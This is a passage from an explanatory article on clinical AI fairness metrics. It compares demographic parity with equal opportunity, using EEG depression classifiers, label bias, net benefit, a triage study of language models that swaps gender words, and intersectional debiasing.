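| Mumtaz, GTSAN | 1.05 / 1.03 / 0.811 | 1.02 / 0.97 / 0.802 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.757 | 1.02 / 1.01 / 0.788 | 1.03 / 0.92 / 0.758 | 1.19 / 1.12 / 0.818 |
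| Mumtaz, 1DCNN-LSTM | 1.12 / 1.00 / 0.995 | 1.12 / 1.01 / 0.994 | 0.93 / 0.89 / 0.895 | 0.96 / 0.88 / 0.951 | 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.874 | 1.13 / 1.00 / 0.992 |
| MODMA, Deep-Asymmetry | 1.26 / 0.90 / 0.901 | 1.24 / 0.92 / 0.902 | 1.17 / 0.82 / 0.856 | 1.15 / 0.82 / 0.856 | 1.05 / 0.75 / 0.833 | 1.36 / 0.96 / 0.909 |
| MODMA, GTSAN | 1.47 / 1.06 / 0.983 | 1.43 / 1.06 / 0.980 | 1.45 / 0.95 / 0.931 | 1.31 / 0.96 / 0.813 | 1.45 / 0.99 / 0.932 | 1.73 / 1.06 / 0.945 |
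| MODMA, 1DCNN-LSTM | 1.60 / 1.16 / 0.950 | 1.45 / 1.06 / 0.982 | 1.00 / 0.73 / 0.810 | 1.37 / 1.01 / 0.979 | 1.61 / 1.15 / 0.942 | 1.60 / 1.16 / 0.950 |
| Rest, Deep-Asymmetry | 0.54 / 1.03 / 0.933 | 0.54 / 1.03 / 0.933 | 0.59 / 1.02 / 0.891 | 0.59 / 1.03 / 0.899 | 0.56 / 1.03 / 0.899 | 0.56 / 1.04 / 0.931 |
| Rest, 1DCNN-LSTM | 0.59 / 0.98 / 0.846 | 0.61 / 1.05 / 0.832 | 0.95 / 1.15 / 0.772 | 0.66 / 1.11 / 0.854 | 0.61 / 1.01 / 0.851 | 0.66 / 1.00 / 0.839 |

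Without debiasing, all eight combinations of dataset and network pass equal opportunity, but six fail demographic parity. In Rest, the demographic parity ratios are 0.54 and 0.59, close to the prevalence ratio of 0.56, while the equal opportunity ratios are 1.03 and 0.98. The equation predicts this pattern for any classifier that makes few errors.

Kwok and colleagues interpret the demographic parity ratios as algorithmic bias, and they suspect that debiasing failed to remove it because the datasets are imbalanced, emphasising the unequal numbers of men and women. But the equation uses the share of each sex that is depressed, not the number of men and women. In Mumtaz and MODMA, that share depends on how many patients and healthy volunteers of each sex the researchers recruited. The same network, with the same error rates, would have a different demographic parity ratio in a clinic where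 those shares were different.

### What happened when debiasing produced parity

In MODMA, massaging brought the demographic parity ratio of the 1DCNN-LSTM from 1.60 to 1.00, which is parity, but lowered its equal opportunity ratio from 1.16 to 0.73 and its F1 from 0.950 to 0.810. The size of the fall in the equal opportunity ratio is expected because, with a prevalence ratio of 1.40 and similar precision for both sexes, a demographic parity ratio of 1 requires an equal opportunity ratio of about 1 ÷ 1.40, or 0.72.

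Kwok and colleagues don't report the true positive rate for each sex, but their figures allow a rough estimate. F1 and precision imply that the overall rate fell from 91% to 79%. If the test data had the same mix of people as the whole dataset, the rate rose from about 85% to 90% for men and fell from about 99% to 66% for women. The model would then have equalized selection rates mainly by missing about a third of the depressed women.

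Other methods achieved demographic parity on MODMA with similarly low equal opportunity ratios. Four of the 18 MODMA results have a demographic parity ratio within the accepted range, and their equal opportunity ratios are all between 0.73 and 0.82. Two of the four are below 0.80, and they are the only results in the study that fail equal opportunity.

Reweighing the same 1DCNN-LSTM had almost the opposite effect. Its equal opportunity ratio improved from 1.16 to 1.01 and its F1 rose to 0.979, while its demographic parity ratio ended at 1.37, close to the prevalence ratio. The network still fails demographic parity, although it is clearly the better detector for both sexes combined.

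Massaging brought both ratios within the accepted range for the 1DCNN-LSTM in Rest, at 0.95 and 1.15, but F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.772. The equation implies that the difference between the sexes then had to appear in the false positive rates. Kwok and colleagues report that this network's equalized odds figure rose from 1.47 to 2.97. Their formula covers both true and false positive rates, but the reported values look like ratios of false positive rates because some are infinite, which happens when a network flags no healthy person of the majority sex. If so, healthy men were about three times as likely as healthy women to be wrongly flagged.

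In the study, debiasing lowered F1 in 29 of 40 comparisons, raised it in 9 and left it unchanged in 2. Many of these changes were tiny. Massaging lowered F1 in all eight of its comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.140.

### People or segments of recordings

Researchers often cut an EEG of several minutes into segments of a few seconds and treat each as a separate example. Kwok and colleagues don't state whether they calculated their test results over people or segments, but segments seem more likely. The 1DCNN-LSTM has an accuracy of 0.995 on Mumtaz, whereas a single error among 58 people would reduce accuracy to 0.983, although an average over repeated runs could also produce 0.995. Some of the networks trained on batches of 128 examples, more than the number of people in Mumtaz or MODMA, so at least the training examples must have been segments.

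Segments from one person resemble each other, so if some are in the training data and others are in the test data, a network can score well by recognising the person instead of the illness. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured this effect with a network that detects Alzheimer's disease. Its accuracy was 99.8% when they divided segments at random and 53.0%, about the same as guessing, when they kept each person's segments together. Only 17 of the 63 published studies they reviewed had clearly avoided the problem.

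Kwok and colleagues used splits provided by the dataset owners, but this doesn't settle whether any person appeared in more than one split. Earlier work with their networks gives some cause for concern. Kang, Kwon and colleagues (2020) introduced one of the networks in *Deep-Asymmetry*, where they cut the Mumtaz recordings into four-second segments, mixed them randomly, and reported 98.85% accuracy. Brookshire and colleagues list the paper behind another, the 1DCNN-LSTM, among those that split segments without keeping each person's together. *TRI-DEP* (2025), a depression study that used MODMA, warns that many studies in the field don't make clear whether they kept people separate across splits.

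Tests on new people usually give much lower scores. *Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response*, which used data from 203 patients with depression and 146 healthy people, reports that its network classified 67.5% of unseen people correctly. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* found that some methods lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy when the data were split by child instead of by segment. However, a high score doesn't prove that the same people were in both the training and test data. *Normative Deviation Modeling for EEG-based Depression Detection* (2026) reports 97.5% accuracy per person on Mumtaz with all of each person's segments in the same fold. The F1 scores of Kwok and colleagues may therefore be inflated, but the published details aren't enough to tell by how much.

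Overlap would distort the fairness ratios as well. Suppose a network applied to the people in Rest had the error rates of the study with 349 participants, detecting 68.4% of depressed people and wrongly flagging 33.3% of healthy ones, among both men and women. It would flag 42% of men and 49% of women, for a demographic parity ratio of 0.86, which passes. A perfect network would have a ratio of 0.56 and fail. The weaker network passes because most of its flags in men, and many in women, are false alarms, which depend much less on who is depressed.

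## Which of the two measures suits a clinical decision?

For a classifier that screens or diagnoses, the equal opportunity ratio is usually the better guide if the labels are reliable. Demographic parity is usually more useful if the labels are doubtful, or if flagged patients receive a scarce resource. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, conclude that no general criteria exist for picking the best measure, so the choice depends on the particular decision.

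### When a missed case is the main harm

A patient can die if sepsis is missed, while a false alarm usually means a blood test and some extra work for a nurse. Hoche and colleagues argue that for a serious condition needing immediate treatment, a higher rate of false alarms is more acceptable than a higher rate of misses. The equal opportunity ratio fits that priority because it depends only on misses.

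The other argument for equal opportunity is that prevalence often differs between groups for reasons unrelated to unfair treatment. *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) notes that many autoimmune disorders are more common in women for biological reasons. In such cases, Hoche and colleagues prefer measures that prevalence doesn't affect, such as equal opportunity. Franco and colleagues likewise treat the demographic parity gap in their chest X-ray results as a description of the predictions, not something to minimise.

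Breast cancer is an extreme example, since only about 1 case in 100 occurs in a man. Among 10,000 women and 10,000 men, 100 of the women and one of the men might have the disease. A classifier that finds all 101 cases with no false alarms has a demographic parity ratio of 0.01. To reach 0.8, it would have to flag 79 healthy men as well, or miss 99 of the 100 women with the disease. Its equal opportunity ratio is 1, a much more sensible result, although missing the single male case would have reduced it to 0.

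Equal opportunity doesn't count healthy people who are wrongly flagged, which matters if a flag leads to a biopsy. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers, but only 19 of the measures were designed for health care. Its 2025 preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, puts equal opportunity under "use with caution" and advises reporting it together with false positive rates.

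### How a perfect ratio can hide undiagnosed patients

An analyst calculates the true positive rate from recorded cases. Suppose the 200 patients in the running example have all recently given birth, and the clinic uses a questionnaire to screen them for postpartum depression. Staff give it to everyone in group A but to only two thirds of group B. In group B, 24 women are depressed, but the clinic has diagnosed and recorded only 16 of them.

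Those 8 women enter the training data with the label 0, so the classifier learns to classify patients like them as healthy. If women who missed the questionnaire also had fewer appointments, for example, the classifier may learn to associate a short medical record with good health.

The developers then test the classifier and find that it detects 9 of group B's 16 recorded cases, compared with 36 of 48 in group A. They adjust it until it detects 12 of the 16, which makes the true positive rate 75% in both groups. If the adjusted classifier also flags 2 of the 8 undiagnosed women, the test counts those two correct flags as false alarms and the six misses as correct answers.

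| Group B after the adjustment | Recorded cases only | All true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 16 | 24 |
| Flagged | 12 | 14 |
| Missed | 4 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 58% |
| Equal opportunity ratio (B ÷ A) | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The size of the error depends on which cases are missing from the records. If the classifier had flagged 6 of the 8 undiagnosed women, also 75%, the true ratio would also have been 1. Missing diagnoses distort the ratio when undiagnosed patients are harder or easier to detect than diagnosed ones. They seem more likely to be harder to detect, because someone who rarely sees a doctor is less likely to get a diagnosis and has less information in her records. The wrong labels also distort F1.

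Label bias can come from measuring devices too. *AI-driven healthcare* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, often overestimate it in people with darker skin. If a hospital used those readings as labels for low oxygen, it would record some of these patients as healthy when they were not.

The affected group can be defined by a medical condition rather than a social category. Hoche and colleagues worked on a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. Their data had no direct label for circulatory failure, so they used high blood lactate combined with low blood pressure. This label works poorly for neurological patients, whose doctors often keep their blood pressure high with drugs.

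Collecting more data with the same faulty label doesn't solve the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) uses the term "performance-invariant bias" for a model that performs equally well in two groups but predicts something that understates one group's need. It proposes using a different label. In a sample of 1,024 patients, its method found a significant difference between the Black and White patients classed as high-risk when the label was total cost, but not when the label was the number of active chronic conditions.

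### Using demographic parity to question the labels

According to Matos and colleagues, the choice of measure should start with whether the labels describe the patients acceptably well. If they do, comparing the model's performance across groups is reasonable. If the labels reflect unequal access to care, a measure that doesn't use them is more appropriate. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) gives the example of a procedure for which doctors have referred too few African American women. A prediction that matched those past referrals would count as correct but still underestimate how serious these women's condition was.

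In the postpartum example, a classifier that reproduced the records perfectly would have an equal opportunity ratio of 1 and a demographic parity ratio of 0.50. Only the demographic parity ratio would give a reason to ask whether group B was healthier or just screened less often. The ratio can't answer that question, so the clinic would have to find out, perhaps by giving the questionnaire to a random sample of women from both groups.

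Matos and colleagues suggest that such a measure might have exposed the bias in the care-management algorithm that predicted costs before it went into use. The published figures make this doubtful. Black patients were about 12% of that study's patients but 17.7% of those the algorithm would have selected, a selection rate roughly one and a half times that of White patients. By demographic parity, the algorithm would have appeared to favour Black patients. Researchers found the bias by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

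Conditional statistical parity refines demographic parity by comparing selection rates only among patients who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their number of chronic illnesses. Matos and colleagues recommend it if no real differences in risk remain after that adjustment. However, it requires a trustworthy measure of need, and records of chronic illness can be incomplete for people who rarely see a doctor.

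### Sharing out scarce places

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) write in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* that fairness in radiology usually means that a model performs equally well for different groups. In liver transplantation, where organs are scarce, it means equal decision rates, with medical urgency and not socioeconomic status deciding who receives a transplant. They also show that the MELD score, which ranks patients with liver disease, can undermine this even though it appears neutral. The score uses creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Women typically have lower creatinine than men, so applying the same standard to both sexes underestimates women's kidney problems and lowers their chance of a transplant.

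Suppose the clinic in the postpartum example has 60 places in a support program. Even if every place goes to a depressed woman, how the clinic divides the places between the groups makes a large difference.

| How the clinic divides 60 places | Places for A | Places for B | Depressed women reached in A | Depressed women reached in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of each group (demographic parity) | 36 | 24 | 75% | 100% |
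| In proportion to recorded cases | 45 | 15 | 94% | 63% |
| In proportion to true cases | 40 | 20 | 83% | 83% |

Dividing the places by recorded cases repeats the under-diagnosis. Demographic parity corrects for it but goes too far, because depression really is more common in group A (40% against 30%). If true prevalence were equal, demographic parity would be right. A clinic that distrusts its records but doesn't know how wrong they are could reasonably start from equal shares. The argument for equal shares is stronger for outreach, such as letters inviting people to be screened, because its purpose is to find cases missing from the records.

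### What the alternatives add

A model is calibrated within groups if its risk scores are accurate in each group, so that about 30% of the patients in any group with a score of 0.3 have the condition. This matters most when doctors act on fixed cut-offs. Guidelines on cardiovascular disease, for example, base treatment decisions on risk cut-offs of 7.5% and 20%. If a model's scores were only two thirds of the true risk in one group, a patient in that group with a 10% risk would score 6.7% and fall below the lower cut-off. However, calibration is measured against the labels, so it can't reveal bias in them. It can also conflict with other measures. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier can't have both equalized odds and equal precision.

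Equalized odds also compares false alarms. Matos and colleagues consider it inadvisable, despite its popularity, because a single figure for both kinds of error is hard to interpret. For the 200 patients, the equalized odds ratio is low, at 0.66, because healthy people in group B get *fewer* false alarms than those in group A, which hardly disadvantages them. Reporting the two rates separately is clearer.

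Net benefit puts a value on the consequences of the classifier's decisions. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapted it for comparing groups:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + (λ ÷ N) × (true positives − w × false positives)

N is the number of people in the group, and λ is the share of the condition's harm that treatment prevents. The weight w is the harm from a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. It equals *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), where *t* is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A group scores 1 if nobody has the condition and nobody gets a false alarm, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment.

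Suppose that, for the 200 patients, treatment prevents half the harm and is worthwhile at a risk of 20%, which makes w 0.25. The classifier then raises net benefit from 0.60 to 0.74 in group A and from 0.80 to 0.85 in group B. It helps both groups and narrows the gap in health between them, although it detects a smaller share of the cases in group B. Net benefit measures how well off each group is as a whole, so a healthy group can score well even if the classifier serves its few ill members poorly.

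Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the formula to a model that refers people to a diabetes prevention program, using data on 477,558 people in the UK. With nobody referred, the score was 0.9801 for White people and 0.9380 for Asian people, who develop diabetes more often. A model that included ethnicity raised both scores and narrowed the gap by 0.0048. They also tried referring a random 5% of people, which should give a ratio of 1 on both demographic parity and equal opportunity. This narrowed the gap by 0.0025, but it did so by making both groups worse off.

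They also looked at lung cancer screening when only 3% of people could have a scan. The choice of thresholds changed the score of the most deprived fifth of the population by up to 4.2 points per 10,000, but the overall score by only 0.8. Giving priority to the most deprived people therefore lowered the overall score very little. Neither ratio would have shown this, although the result depends on the values assumed for treatment and false alarms.

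### Changing one word in a case description

Some hospitals are testing language models to help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Because these models read text, a researcher can change "female" to "male" in a case description, leave the clinical details alone and see whether the answer changes. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, did this with 9,346 pairs of descriptions based on emergency records from Boston, changing the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale.

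The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. The share of patients placed in the two most urgent levels differed between women and men by only 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. A demographic parity check can miss such changes when they cancel out. If being described as female moves ten patients into the two most urgent levels and ten others out of them, the overall share stays the same.

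Much of this variation is probably random, so gender may not have caused all the changes. Removing the name, age and gender should make the two descriptions in a pair identical, but Nemotron-3-Super, the model with the 43.8% figure, then gave different ratings in 63.5% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave different ratings in about 12% of pairs with or without those details.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, since random variation should not favour either sex. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changes that made the female version less urgent outnumbered those that made the male version less urgent by 2.15 to 1. The ratio fell to 1.00 without the personal details. When Young and Matthews changed the gender but kept the name, the ratio was 1.57, so the gender word alone had an effect. In Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio was 1.34 when both name and gender changed and 1.00 when only the gender changed.

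These descriptions leave out much of what a triage nurse notices, such as how ill the patient looks and whether they can walk. The test also measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model could pass by giving both versions the same wrong rating. A changed rating isn't always an error, because sex can be medically relevant.

### What researchers use in practice

Studies that compare groups mostly use performance-based measures such as equal opportunity. Of the 435 such studies in the review by Liu and colleagues, 346 used performance-based measures and 134 used measures based on selection rates, with some using both.

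*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 studies that tried to reduce bias, mostly concerning race or ethnicity. All 35 used group measures, and none checked whether similar individuals got similar predictions. Sixteen compared some version of accuracy, nine used parity-based measures, eight used calibration, six used equal opportunity and three used equalized odds. Only two studies used both a parity-based measure and equal opportunity, so few researchers could have noticed the two disagreeing.

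Of the 35 studies, 86% reported that their methods worked, but each judged success by its own criteria. None asked patients or other affected people how large a reduction in bias would matter, and none tested its model in real care. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. The search for their review ended in November 2022.

Fairness checks can be absent outside research on bias. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness measure.

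### Can any ratio show that care is fair?

Some critics think the debate over measures misses the larger problem. GMJ News' *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026) reports on an editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* arguing that hospitals must also address biased training data and the settings in which they use AI. Hoche and colleagues distinguish a fair model from fair outcomes. A model may detect cases equally well in two groups, but if doctors dismiss its warnings more often for one group, that group will still get worse care. A hospital can also use an unfair model in a way that makes up for its faults.

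Matos and colleagues object to making parity itself the goal. They prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group, partly because developers can achieve equality by making results worse for the better-served group.

These are good reasons not to treat a ratio of 1 as proof of fairness, but the measurements are still necessary. A hospital can't tell whether doctors are dismissing correct warnings in one group unless it counts the warnings and the cases by group. Setting a minimum standard for each group requires the same counts. If the minimum true positive rate were 70%, the classifier in the running example would fail because it detects only 56% of cases in group B. A classifier that detected 60% in both groups would also fail, despite an equal opportunity ratio of 1.

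## Why can a model be severely biased on several attributes at once?

A model that fails fairness checks on sex, age, race and education may fail all four for the same reason. Each check groups the same missed cases and false alarms by a different trait, so poor results in one small group can affect every ratio. The traits are also correlated with each other and with illness, and a model can often infer a trait from its inputs even when that trait isn't one of them.

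### One group, several failures

Suppose 100 people have a condition: 25 young men, 25 young women, 25 older men and 25 older women. Each is an intersectional group, defined by two or more attributes together. The table shows how many cases two invented classifiers detect.

| Group | Cases | Detected by the first classifier | Detected by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 25 | 20 (80%) | 20 (80%) |
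| Young women | 25 | 20 (80%) | 10 (40%) |
| Older men | 25 | 20 (80%) | 10 (40%) |
| Older women | 25 | 5 (20%) | 20 (80%) |
| Equal opportunity ratio, women ÷ men | | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Equal opportunity ratio, older ÷ young | | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Lowest group rate ÷ highest | | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first classifier detects 40 of the 50 men with the condition and 25 of the 50 women, so its equal opportunity ratio by sex is 0.625. It also detects 40 of the 50 young people and 25 of the 50 older people, so its ratio by age is the same. Both ratios are low because the classifier misses too many older women. It detects the condition in young women and older men at the same rate as in young men, and if it found 15 more of the older women, both ratios would be 1. An analyst who saw only the two ratios might report separate biases against women and older people.

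The second classifier passes both checks because it detects 30 of 50 cases in each of the four groups checked, which are men, women, young people and older people. But it detects only 40% of cases in young women and in older men, compared with 80% in young men and in older women. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a model that looks fair on each attribute separately but is unfair to combinations of them.

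*Intersectionality in Mental Health Care*, a Fairlearn toolkit tutorial by Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom, has a more detailed example of one group causing two gaps. They trained a model on 10,000 simulated patients to tell schizophrenia from affective disorders such as depression, and tested it on 1,000 more. They compared false positives because a wrong diagnosis of schizophrenia brings stigma and treatment with worse side effects. Among patients with affective disorders, the model diagnosed schizophrenia in 12.6% of Black patients and 4.4% of White patients. Most of that gap came from Black men, whose rate was 28%, compared with 7.7% for Black women.

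The published rates correspond to 7 errors among 25 Black men and 6 among 78 Black women. They also imply a sex gap, with error rates of 8.3% for all men (13 of 157) and 5.5% for all women (14 of 255). Without the 25 Black men, the men's rate would be 4.5%, lower than the women's. The data were simulated to reproduce a known pattern, the high rate of schizophrenia diagnoses in Black men, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

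Studies of real patients also find differences within groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* measured how often a chest X-ray model labelled patients with disease as healthy. The rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Both groups were large (29,209 and 25,350), so small sample sizes can't explain the gap.

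In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) retrained the final layers of a model that predicts death in intensive care. They used equal numbers of patients from each of the 30 combinations of five ethnicity categories, two genders and three types of insurance. They then tested the model on 4,400 stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital, and divided the patients by the same three attributes.

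The model identified 80.5% of the Black patients who died. But among Black women, it identified 17 of the 18 who died with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and only 2 of the 5 who died with "other" insurance. Five deaths are too few to establish a rate. In the four largest groups of White patients, with 41 to 101 deaths each, detection rates ranged from 68% to 78%. The lowest rate is 0.87 times the highest, so the overall rate for White patients hides a difference, but not a severe one.

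The false positive rates varied more. For patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other", the overall rate was 28%. Among women in this group, it was 37% for those with Medicare (about 39 of 105 survivors) and 21% for those with "other" insurance (about 19 of 90).

### When attributes overlap

Correlation between attributes can make a classifier fail on additional attributes. Suppose half of the 100 people with the condition left school early, and education makes no difference to detection within any of the four groups. If the early leavers are spread evenly over the groups, the first classifier detects 65% of cases at both levels of education, so the ratio of the two detection rates is 1.

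Older women often had less access to education, so early school leaving is unlikely to be spread evenly across the groups. If 20 of the 25 older women left school early, compared with 10 of the 25 people in each other group, the classifier detects 56% of cases among early leavers (28 of 50) and 74% among everyone else (37 of 50). The equal opportunity ratio by education is then 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. The classifier now appears biased by sex, age and education, although it still performs poorly only for older women.

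An analyst can test for this by comparing levels of education among older women only. In this example, the classifier detects 4 of the 20 early leavers and 1 of the other 5, or 20% of each. Real data would rarely be this clear with so few people. The same problem affects the insurance categories in MIMIC-IV. Since Medicare mainly covers older people, a gap between insurance types may be partly an age gap.

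### When illness is more common in some groups

Even a perfect model can fail demographic parity on several attributes at once, because it selects patients in each group at the rate the outcome occurs in that group. Lett and colleagues used 160,016 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to study models that predict which patients will be admitted. The hospital admitted patients in 38.8% of visits by White patients and 13.7% of visits by Black patients, and in 34.9% of visits by men and 25.5% of visits by women. A model that predicted every admission correctly would have a demographic parity ratio of 0.35 by race and 0.73 by sex. It would probably also fail on age, since admitted patients were on average 12 years older than those sent home.

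Lett and colleagues concluded from these differences that demographic parity was the wrong goal for their models. That conclusion is reasonable if the admission decisions were sound. But if doctors sent home Black patients they should have admitted, part of the racial gap is label bias, and the low ratio is a useful warning of it.

Prevalence can affect a model's equal opportunity ratio unless the model is perfect. If depression is more common in women in the training data, the model may give a woman a higher risk score than a man with the same questionnaire answers. In logistic regression, such effects add up across attributes. Suppose the model puts a man's risk at 25%, and being a woman, having a low income and having diabetes each multiply the odds by 1.5. (The odds are the chance of having the condition divided by the chance of not having it.) With the same answers, a woman would score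 33%, a woman with a low income 43%, and a woman with a low income and diabetes 53%.

At a threshold of 50%, the model flags only the last of these four people. If all four are depressed, it misses the three who have fewer of the traits associated with depression. Over many patients, this lowers the detection rate at once for men, people with higher incomes and people without diabetes.

In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (2024), Dang, Cascarano and colleagues found much the same pattern in four populations. They trained models on data about people's circumstances, habits and health, and compared true positive rates between groups defined by up to eight kinds of attribute, including sex, ethnicity, income and other illnesses. The table gives their results by sex for logistic regression.

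| Population | People | With depression | Women's true positive rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN, US children followed to age 18 | 911 | 363 (40%) | 41 points |
| FUUS, students in Nice | 4,184 | 528 (13%) | no significant difference |
| NHANES, US health survey | 36,259 | 3,168 (9%) | 17 points |
| UK Biobank, British volunteers | 461,033 | 18,112 (4%) | 11 points |

Depression was more common in women than in men in every population except the students, who were also the only population without a significant gap in detection between the sexes. The models detected a larger share of cases in people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes than in people without them. In the US survey, people with low incomes had more depression than people with high incomes, and their detection rate was 25 points higher. Among the students, foreigners had higher rates of both depression and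 detection than French students.

These results fit the explanation based on prevalence, although the four populations also differ in age, size and how researchers identified depression. The models often missed depression in groups usually considered privileged, such as men and people with high incomes. Groups with better detection also tended to have higher false positive rates.

Dang and colleagues suggest that richer data can reduce a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. Sex was the most important input in LONGSCAN, where the model had at most 23 variables and the gap was 41 points. Sex ranked much lower in the US survey and UK Biobank, which had 86 and 143 variables and far more people.

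### Why leaving out an attribute seldom helps

When Wang and colleagues removed race from the inputs of their schizophrenia model, the false positive rate stayed at 12.6% for Black patients and 28% for Black men. Other inputs still carried much of the same information. Among simulated patients with affective disorders, Black men reported less rumination (a symptom of depression) and more tension (a symptom of schizophrenia) than White men did. Both were among the three inputs with the most weight in the original model.

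The ratio between Black and White patients rose from 2.9 to 3.8 because the White patients' rate fell from 4.4% to 3.3%. For men the ratio rose from 5.2 to 6.9. The rates imply that the only change was one fewer error among 74 White men, so the higher ratios do not indicate a serious deterioration.

Human judgement may have the same weakness. The tutorial describes a 2004 study in which clinicians read transcripts of psychiatric interviews with cues to the patient's race removed. The clinicians still rated Black men as having more psychotic symptoms. Possible reasons include barriers to care that leave people more severely ill by the time clinicians assess them, and distrust that clinicians mistake for paranoia.

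Dang and colleagues also tried removing the sensitive attribute, but this only partly closed the gaps. When they compared five methods across 32 combinations of model, dataset and attribute, removing the attribute never got the best combined score for accuracy and equal opportunity.

### When each attribute has its own cause

Sometimes a model does have several problems. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) separated two of them in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* by controlling who was in the training data. They trained models to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using seven mixes of men and women and three mixes of ages, and tested them on balanced sets of patients. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

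The sex gap depended mostly on the training data. Models trained mainly on men worked better for men, but when the training data had equal numbers of each sex, the standard model performed about equally well for both. Across age groups, however, performance was best in patients aged 50 or under even when most of the training images came from older people.

Collecting more images of women could therefore fix the sex gap, but more images of older patients probably wouldn't fix the age gap. Raumanns and colleagues did no formal significance tests and used only five random splits of the data for each mix, so small differences between their models mean little. The age gap persisted across all three age mixes, which is stronger evidence.

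### What happens to the other attributes when one is corrected

Correcting bias on one attribute can reduce, increase or barely affect bias on the others, depending on which patients' results change. The first classifier, for example, finds only 5 of 25 cases in older women. A developer could lower the threshold for women until the classifier finds 40 of the 50 women with the condition, the same as for men. Even if it finds all 25 young women with the condition, it must also find 15 older women to reach 40. In that case, the equal opportunity ratio by age rises from 0.625 to 0.78.

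The developer could instead raise the threshold for men until the classifier finds only 25 of the 50 men. Making results worse for the better-served group to equalise the two is called levelling down. If the 15 newly missed cases are all older men, the classifier finds 10 of 50 older people and 40 of 50 young people. The ratio by sex is again 1, but the ratio by age drops to 0.25.

Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, tested such side effects on two sets of health records. One covered 10,673 people in addiction treatment, and the models predicted who would fail to complete it. The other covered 9,349 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and the models predicted death. They applied three debiasing methods, including their own, to race alone, to sex alone and to both. They measured each gap as the average of the difference in true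 positive rates and the difference in false positive rates. The table gives the addiction results in percentage points, with the range across the three methods.

| Attribute corrected | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 | 5.74 |
| Race | 2.05–4.02 | 5.92–6.52 |
| Sex | 5.75–6.12 | 2.12–3.92 |
| Both together | 2.62–3.95 | 3.15–4.55 |

With every method, correcting for either race or sex widened the gap for the other. The effects were similar in the sepsis records, where correcting for race with Wang and Yang's own method reduced the race gap from 7.5 to 2.2 points but widened the sex gap from 3.5 to 3.9. When they corrected for sex instead, the sex gap shrank to 1.4 points but the race gap grew to 8.4.

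The harm was much smaller than the benefit and may be partly due to chance. The addiction test set contained only about 37 non-White patients who failed to complete treatment. Detecting one more or one fewer would change the race gap by about 1.4 points, whereas correcting for sex bias increased it by at most 1.0. Wang and Yang averaged over five training runs, but this doesn't add patients to the test set. The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it seems if they were tested on the same patients.

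Correcting both attributes together reduced both gaps in the addiction data, though usually by less than correcting either one alone. With Wang and Yang's method, the model's overall detection rate also fell from 81% to 77%. Correcting the attributes one after the other tended to improve the first more. Correcting race first left gaps of 2.5 points for race and 3.8 for sex, while correcting sex first left gaps of 3.7 for race and 2.9 for sex. It is unclear from the sepsis results whether simultaneous or sequential correction is better, because the paper gives two different sets of gaps for the simultaneous method (2.7 and 3.1 points in one table, 3.1 and 2.0 in another).

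*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) compared many debiasing methods and found that correcting bias on one attribute did less harm to fairness on another when the two were more positively correlated. If most people underserved on one attribute are also underserved on the other, the same correction reaches both groups, but if they are mostly different people, it can shift errors from one group to the other.

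In the depression study, Dang and colleagues likewise found that correcting bias on one attribute could worsen it on another when the two attributes were negatively correlated. Mitigation often harmed other attributes, but not always, and removing an attribute from the inputs was more likely to cause harm than adjusting the model's outputs after training. By contrast, *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2024) found that correcting bias on any one of four attributes also improved fairness on the other three.

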